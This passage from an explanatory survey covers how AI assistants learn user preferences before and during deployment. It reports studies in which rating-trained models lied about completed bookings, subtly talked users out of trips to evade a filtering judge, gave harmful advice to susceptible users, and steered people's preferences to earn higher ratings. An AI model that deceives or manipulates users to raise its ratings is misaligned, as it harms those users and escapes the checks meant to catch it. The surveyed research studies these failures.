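The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that gave the judge written principles and one that trained the model against the conversations the judge had rejected. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead. For example, it asked whether they wanted to visit New York in this weather, which was harder for the judge to detect. In the therapy and political chats,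 filtering removed most of the overt harm, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

Public benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often failed to distinguish the trained models from the original. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. Written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because the models usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

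The study's main weakness is that its users were all language models following the researchers' instructions. Williams and colleagues call the risky-advice setup unrealistic because trying something harmful always led to a good experience. The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behavior, or whether today's much stronger models would learn it as quickly, though the behavior also occurred in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o episode is evidence that real users' ratings can push a product in the same direction, although OpenAI didn't report that the model targeted particular users.

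### Satisfying people by changing what they want

In the booking task, the model misled people about what had happened. A system can also earn better ratings by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They let θ, the parameters that describe what the person wants, change during the interaction, partly because of what the system does.

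In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the totals are:

| Steps the system plans for | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
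| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore change him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. It can do this without deceiving him, and he is satisfied by the end. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if people would be happier on average after a permanent change than they could ever be without it, a system that maximizes their ratings over a long enough period will bring about that change.

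Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system optimized only for the next click will keep using such headlines. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction should therefore help with flattery that people come to resent, but not with flattery they come to like.

Learning everything before deployment doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the developer fits a reward model to Bob's wishes while he is a conspiracy theorist, then leaves it fixed. The system will keep him that way, and if he changes his mind, it will push him back toward those beliefs. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Fitting a new reward model every few months may not end the lock-in, because Bob will say he still wants what he is getting.

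A fixed reward model can even cause someone to lose the preferences it was learned from. For example, Derek wants to be a poet more than anything, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this wish will encourage him to become a poet, and he will then find that he hates the life.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the person's first preferences, their last ones, and the ones they would have had without the system. Each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Their own proposal allows only behavior that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, that leaves nothing for the system to do. It would also rule out much good teaching if students who hate mathematics would rather not come to enjoy it.

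The earlier calculations about flights and hotels assumed that the traveler's preferences stayed fixed. That is reasonable for one booking, but less so for an assistant that talks to someone every day for a year, whether or not its weights change. With live updating, the developer can also find and reinforce whatever influence on users raises ratings across millions of people.

### Poisoned ratings and private data

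People can also give dishonest feedback. Williams and colleagues list this as one reason that ratings may reward harmful behavior. They also suggest, without testing it, that someone could train a model to misbehave only with users who fit a particular profile.

How easily a group can poison the updates depends on the signal. Suppose a million people use a model and 1% of them leave one rating each, for 10,000 ratings. A group with 500 accounts, or 0.05% of the users, could leave ten ratings per account and supply 5,000 more, a third of the total. Accepted suggestions are harder to poison because every user supplies them, so the same group would contribute a tiny share. A developer can limit how much each account counts, but that also reduces the influence of an honest user with an unusual need.

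Live updating raises a privacy question that learning within a task can mostly avoid. An assistant that keeps what it learns only within the conversation can discard it afterward. Once training has spread a conversation's effect across the shared weights, the developer can't simply delete that effect. Training on rewards probably reveals less than training a model to copy what people typed, but the interactions still have to pass through the developer's systems. Cursor's two accounts don't discuss privacy.

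### Testing a model that keeps changing

Before a conventional release, testers can spend weeks on the version the public will get. With a release every five hours, the model would change 67 times during a two-week test, so Cursor has to rely on automatic tests that fit within each cycle.

Small losses can also build up. Tests might allow each version to score up to 0.1 points below the one before, because differences that small are usually noise. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the model could then be 10 points worse without ever failing a test. Comparing every version with a fixed earlier one would catch this if the tests measured the ability that was getting worse. OpenAI's tests didn't measure it, even though the company had far more than five hours for testing.

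Frequent releases are safer in one way, because each changes the model less and the developer already has a fast way to replace a bad one. Composer's developer could replace a bad version the same day. Fast replacement helps most with faults that show up quickly in the data, such as Composer's falling rate of edits. Manipulation of a few users, or a slow change in what people want, might not show up in the data at all.

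### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that directly address updating a model after release. Its main provisions cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Before these systems go on the market, providers must put them through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements.

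A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Taken literally, this could require a new assessment after every retraining, so Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to *Recital 128* of the Act, changes from such learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start.

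A provider can't know in advance what a system will learn from user feedback, but it can set limits. The provider of a hiring system might state in its documents, for example, that accuracy will stay above 85% and differ by no more than 3 points between groups of applicants. An update that widened the gap from 2 to 2.5 points would be within the plan, while one that widened it to 4 points might need a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, reads the exception this way. It notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. Very wide limits would make the exception easy to use but the original test less informative.

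CERRE also describes cases that the text doesn't settle. A company might retrain a hiring system on the last 12 months of applications and find that its accuracy has changed slightly for some groups. In a hospital, one vendor might follow its approved plan to improve a system that scores patients' surgical risk, and disrupt another vendor's alarm system that uses those scores. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but the combination has changed. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the subject.

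*Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring system ranks one group low, few of its members get jobs, so few appear in next year's data as successful employees. Retraining on that data would then seem to confirm the ranking.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for systems covered by EU product-safety laws. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation doesn't specify whether many small updates can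 add up to a significant change. EU data-protection law still applies to personal data.

Most of the products in this section would fall outside these provisions even after 2028, because a coding assistant or a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to judge a change against. A company that builds a recruiting tool on top of a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs an assessment. If the chatbot's developer then retrains it on user ratings, the recruiting tool may change even though its provider did nothing. Whether that counts as a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned for in its own assessment.

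## Dividing the learning between before and during

What a developer learns before a task, from annotators, demonstrations or earlier users, becomes the system's starting belief about what a new user wants. The system then revises that belief based on what the user says and chooses. This works well when the starting belief roughly fits the user and the system revises it quickly enough when it doesn't.

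### How quickly a person's own evidence takes over

Suppose the assistant wants to know how much a traveler would pay to avoid a six o'clock flight. Past users give it an average, μ, and a variance, τ², which measures how much people differ. Each choice the traveler makes is a noisy reading of their own figure, with variance σ². If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, Bayes' rule gives this estimate after n readings:

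estimate = w × (average of the person's readings) + (1 − w) × μ

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

The prior counts for as much as σ²/τ² readings, so the person's own evidence outweighs it once n is larger than that.

As a made-up example, let the average be €40, with a standard deviation of €20 between people and €40 of noise in each reading. Then σ²/τ² = 1,600/400 = 4. One traveler would really pay €45, and another, who can't drive in the dark, would pay €120. If their readings average out to the truth, the estimates are:

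| Readings | Weight on the person's own evidence | Typical traveler (€45) | Unusual traveler (€120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | €40 | €40 |
| 1 | 20% | €41 | €56 |
| 4 | 50% | €42.50 | €80 |
| 12 | 75% | €43.75 | €100 |
| 36 | 90% | €44.50 | €112 |

If the assistant relies on one reading alone, its typical error (root mean square) is €40. Adding the prior reduces this to about €9 for the first traveler but raises it to about €64 for the unusual one. The prior improves the estimate for anyone whose true figure is within √(2τ² + σ²/n) of the average. Here that is about 99% of travelers after one reading, and at least 84% however many readings the assistant takes.

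Most people gain from what the assistant learned about others. On the breakfast tasks, for example, REVOIR did better with other people's preferences in its prompt. But a single booking may provide only three or four readings of a traveler's preferences, so someone with unusual preferences could finish the trip before the assistant has learned them.

A narrow dataset makes this worse. If the developer's annotators were all alike and their data gave a standard deviation of €5 instead of €20, the prior would carry as much weight as 64 readings. After 12 readings, the assistant would estimate the unusual traveler's figure at about €53 instead of €100.

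### A starting belief that excludes the truth

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the person does.

Suppose a traveler won't take short flights because of their emissions, but the assistant considers only "price first" and "comfort first", at 50% each. In each round it offers a cheap early flight and an expensive direct one, and the traveler rejects both. Let a price-first traveler do this 9% of the time, a comfort-first traveler 16%, and someone who won't fly 98%. The probability of "won't fly" then depends on where it started:

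| Starting probability | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 28% | 94% |

If the starting probability is zero, the assistant ends up 95% sure that the traveler puts comfort first, so it looks for a better seat. If the starting probability is one in a thousand, it looks for a train instead.

A developer can't list every possible wish, but an assistant can notice when none of its hypotheses fits. For example, even a comfort-first traveler would reject everything five times in a row only about once in 10,000 cases. The robots in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* use this kind of check. The check's main limitation is that a long, flexible list of hypotheses usually contains one that fits reasonably well, so the robot can mistake a missing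 hypothesis for slight noise. It also can't distinguish a wrong list of wishes from a wrong model of how people act on them.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how much data collected beforehand can save later. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, has three stages:

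1. It learns a policy by imitating an expert's recorded behavior.
2. It draws a boundary around that policy, wide enough to include the expert's true policy with high probability. The width shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations.
3. It tries policies inside the boundary and asks a person to compare pairs of complete attempts.

Apart from constants and some logarithms, the total regret over T comparisons is at most

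√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ)

where γ is the probability of the rarest step that the expert ever takes. With 100 comparisons and γ = 0.01, the expression is 47 for ten demonstrations, 6.2 for 1,000 and 0.6 for 100,000. For a fixed number of comparisons, the regret therefore falls toward zero as demonstrations accumulate, but cutting it to a tenth eventually takes 100 times as many. Rare situations also make γ small and the bound weaker.

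In four simulated tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or comparisons alone. The proof assumes that people's answers follow the standard choice rule, that the system knows which features matter, and that the expert's policy is among the candidates. It also assumes that the expert does exactly what the person answering the questions wants.

That last assumption is reasonable for a robot learning a skill, but not for an assistant learning one traveler's taste from other travelers. BRIDGE never tries anything outside its boundary, which has the same effect as giving everything outside it a prior probability of zero. Macuglia and colleagues found that a boundary drawn too tightly can exclude the best policy. If the demonstrations came from people who like cheap flights, collecting more of them would tighten the boundary around the wrong policy for a traveler who doesn't like cheap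 flights.

### Allowing for the difference between this user and others

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, include that difference in the model. Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, turns a fixed set of comparisons into a starting belief about θ. In each round, it draws one θ at random from its current belief, offers the best option for that θ, and updates the belief based on the person's response. The random draw makes the algorithm try options that might be good, but less often as the belief narrows.

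The rater who made the comparisons is described by two numbers, β and λ. β is the measure of reliability in the choice rule. λ measures how close the rater's weights are to the true weights, around which they vary with variance 1/λ². When the system is adapting to one user, λ measures how closely that user resembles the population, and 1/λ² plays the same role as τ² in the flight example.

On synthetic data with ten options, as few as five comparisons from a mediocre rater reduced regret by 25–50%. The algorithm still beat the alternatives when its values for β or λ were wrong. In theory, its regret stops growing if the dataset is very large and comes from a nearly ideal rater.

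The analysis assumes that the set of options is finite, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that every option has a chance of appearing in the comparisons. During the task, the person also has to give each option a numerical score, which Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge tends to be noisier than a comparison. The experiments provide little evidence about unusual users, because the default λ of 100 puts each of the rater's weights within about 0.01 of the truth. Comparisons pooled from many people also can't reveal λ for a new user unless the records show who made each one.

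### A large model to start with and a small one to adapt

A robot may not have time to retrain a large model while someone is loading the dishwasher. Newman, Paxton and colleagues therefore use a large network only to set the starting weights of a small one (*Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, 2024).

In the simulated task, a person picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if it is in the wrong place. The small model has one weight for each pairing of an object and a location. A correction lowers the object's weight for the location the robot chose and raises its weight for the location the person chose. The large network, a transformer, learned beforehand from 1,000 simulated people's preferences, which fell into four broad groups.

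This was the share of correct placements for new simulated people, before any weights changed:

| Objects and locations | Starting weights from a simple linear model | Starting weights from the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.5% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| 25 | 28.9% | 41.2% |

As the corrections came in, the small model did about as well as a transformer that kept retraining. In the largest version, each of its updates takes 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for the transformer.

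The researchers then switched each person's preferences halfway through, after ten rounds of tidying. The small model lost the least accuracy immediately after the switch, but the transformer recovered faster in the largest version. One likely reason is that a correction changes only two of the small model's 625 weights, so when a person moves a blue bowl, the model's predictions for a blue cup stay the same.

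All the participants were simulated, and they corrected every mistake at once, which made learning easier. Newman and colleagues also ask what happens to people whose preferences the dataset doesn't represent. The robot can still adapt to them, but they have to make more of the corrections.

### People who are still finding out what they like

People don't always know what they want, although we have assumed so far that they do. A traveler who has never taken a night train can't say how much they would like it, so the assistant can't learn this from a questionnaire.

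Chan and colleagues model this as a game with four options, each with an unknown probability of success. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests an option, and the robot picks that option or a different one. The person sees whether the robot's choice succeeded, but the robot sees only the person's suggestions.

If the person already knows which option is best and usually suggests it, the robot can pick whatever they suggest most often, but this fails when the person is still learning. Suppose someone's usual hotel is good half the time and a new one is good 70% of the time. They try the new hotel once, have a bad night, and never suggest it again. This happens to at least 30% of people who always choose what has worked best so far. An assistant that copies their habits will keep booking the usual hotel. Averaged over all such people, the loss is at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 good stays per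 trip, however many trips they take.

Chan and colleagues trained one robot to assist each of several simulated learners, and another to assist someone who already knows what is best but sometimes slips. This is how many successes each robot added or lost over 50 rounds:

| How the person learns | Robot trained for this kind of learner | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
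| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Favors uncertain options that might be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks what has worked best, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Plays almost perfectly alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the person would have done better alone than with a robot that assumed they already knew what they liked. The most successful human partner switched options after every failure. This is a poor strategy for a person playing alone, but it lets the robot infer from each suggestion how the previous round went.

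In a version where the robot could act first, it learned to try things on the person's behalf, watch what they chose, and then settle on the best option. A travel assistant could do the same by suggesting a single night train, which would be safer than booking it because the traveler bears the risk of a bad night.

These learners were all simple programs, and a robot trained for one kind often did harm when paired with another. In a similar game with real people, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* that working with an agent slightly better than they are can make people perform much better, while working with one that is equally good can make them perform much worse. A developer therefore can't predict how much an assistant will help just by testing it on its own.

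### People who change the request

A person can also know what they want and change the instructions while the agent is working. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks such as shopping and finding routes. A new message, sent 60% of the way through the agent's original run, added a detail, corrected a mistake or withdrew a requirement.

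These are success rates for the three Claude models, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Missing detail, no message | Message adds the detail | Mistaken request, no message | Message corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 2% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 4% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 5% | 37% |

Three models with downloadable weights succeeded in 22–30% of cases when the message added a detail. Most successful agents finished within about ten actions of receiving the message. Messages that withdrew a requirement made less difference, because agents often succeeded without them.

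When an agent learns that an assumption was wrong, it has to find and redo everything it did based on that assumption, as well as update its belief. In one failure, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip would start at Randyland. The agent may have taken in the message, but it left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route.

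In another test, Zou and colleagues divided the necessary information among up to three messages. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with all three. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three messages than with two. The researchers attribute this to later messages interfering with earlier ones, but the difference was only one task out of 165.

The benchmark tests something narrower than its title suggests, because nobody had really changed their mind. A language model wrote the messages, and the original request and the messages together always added up to the original task. The main comparison is with agents that never received the message, so an agent could also have failed because the website was difficult to use. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

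### Remembering preferences between tasks

An assistant that keeps notes can start the next trip with what it learned during the last one. Those notes then serve as a prior and, like any prior, can be out of date.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, write the update for a person whose preferences can change:

new belief ∝ P(evidence | wishes now) × sum over earlier wishes of [P(wishes now | earlier wishes) × old belief]

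In the flight example, two rejections made the assistant about 98% sure that the traveler put comfort first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the traveler's priorities have switched before the next trip. The assistant's confidence then falls to 89%, almost the same as after the first rejection. If the traveler now picks a cheap early flight, its confidence drops to 64%. An assistant that assumed priorities never change would still be 93% sure about comfort.

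The 10% has to come from data on how people change. *HorizonBench* (2026) provides some, with 83,024 ratings that 160 people gave over 13 weeks. It uses them to simulate six months of conversations for 360 users, who mention life events without saying how their preferences have changed. It concludes that remembering what someone said and knowing what they prefer now are separate abilities.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, examine memories that become outdated without anyone saying so. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should not then suggest cycling when the user asks for a commuting plan. The table averages results over 400 such scenarios:

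| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question asks whether the old fact still holds | 81% | 20% | 90% |
| A request wrongly assumes that it does | 22% | 0% | 77% |
| An ordinary request depends on the change | 63% | 6% | 38% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ordinary models, with 55% overall. It usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, but accepted the same fact when a request assumed it was true. CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, checks each new piece of information against older memories as it arrives and marks which ones no longer apply. This raised a weak model's overall score from 9% to 68%. But the weak model with CUPMem did worse than Gemini alone in the last row, which is closest to normal use.

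Recording when a preference applies also helps. Lu and colleagues' HabitusMem stores each belief with its evidence, where it applies, and whether the user has replaced or withdrawn it. A request for oat milk with one delivery then doesn't affect every later order, and a gift for a friend doesn't count as the user's own taste. HabitusMem outperformed the other memory systems tested on two benchmarks. It doesn't calculate probabilities, so the formula above describes its aim rather than its method. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) uses a more numerical method, which detects shifts by combining an average of recent turns with a longer-running one.

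Even an accurate memory is useful only if the assistant acts on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested recall and behavior on the same preferences and found that the best systems acted on at most two-thirds of the ones they remembered. In one example, an assistant learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email and stores it correctly, but later recommends a Thai dish without considering the allergy.

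### Which values to learn when

The formula for the weight of a prior suggests roughly how to divide the learning. If nearly everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't forward their medical records to strangers, τ is small, and thousands of other people's judgments predict a new user's view better than a few of that user's own reactions. People disagree much more about early flights, so τ is large and a few of the user's own choices outweigh the prior.

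A system also needs to learn about irreversible actions beforehand, because it can learn from the person during a task only after they react, and a reaction to deleted photos comes too late. It also needs to learn beforehand about harm to people other than the user, because the user's corrections don't reflect that harm.

Shared prohibitions have to be hard to change as well as correct. If an assistant relearned them from each user, a persistent user could talk it out of them, and anyone who altered its memory could remove them. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes an agent that tries to distinguish real changes in preference from tampering, and asks the user when the two seem about equally likely. Stored memories can't change the agent's safety component because it is separate from the part that personalizes.

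The developer can impose a fixed prohibition on an action without giving the assistant a prior of zero that anyone wants it. For example, an assistant can learn that someone wants to read their partner's email, understand the request, and still refuse it.

Most personal and situational preferences are better learned during the task because they vary between people and situations. For example, someone may want the cheapest hotel when traveling alone but a quiet one when traveling with a baby. Many of these preferences also never come up, and a mistake about one usually does little harm.

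Some values can't be learned entirely before deployment or entirely during a task. The developer can't know which users have a peanut allergy, and the assistant can't safely find out by trial and error because the first mistake could be fatal. But the developer can make the assistant ask about allergies before it orders food for someone new. Similarly, the developer can require the assistant to get permission before permanently deleting anything, and the user can then decide which photos to delete.

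Rules can also have exceptions that nobody foresaw. An assistant that must never share medical records may be the only one able to tell an ambulance crew about a patient's medication. Unless it can make exceptions during a task, the crew has to treat the patient without that information, but if it can, someone could try to get the records by pretending to be the crew.
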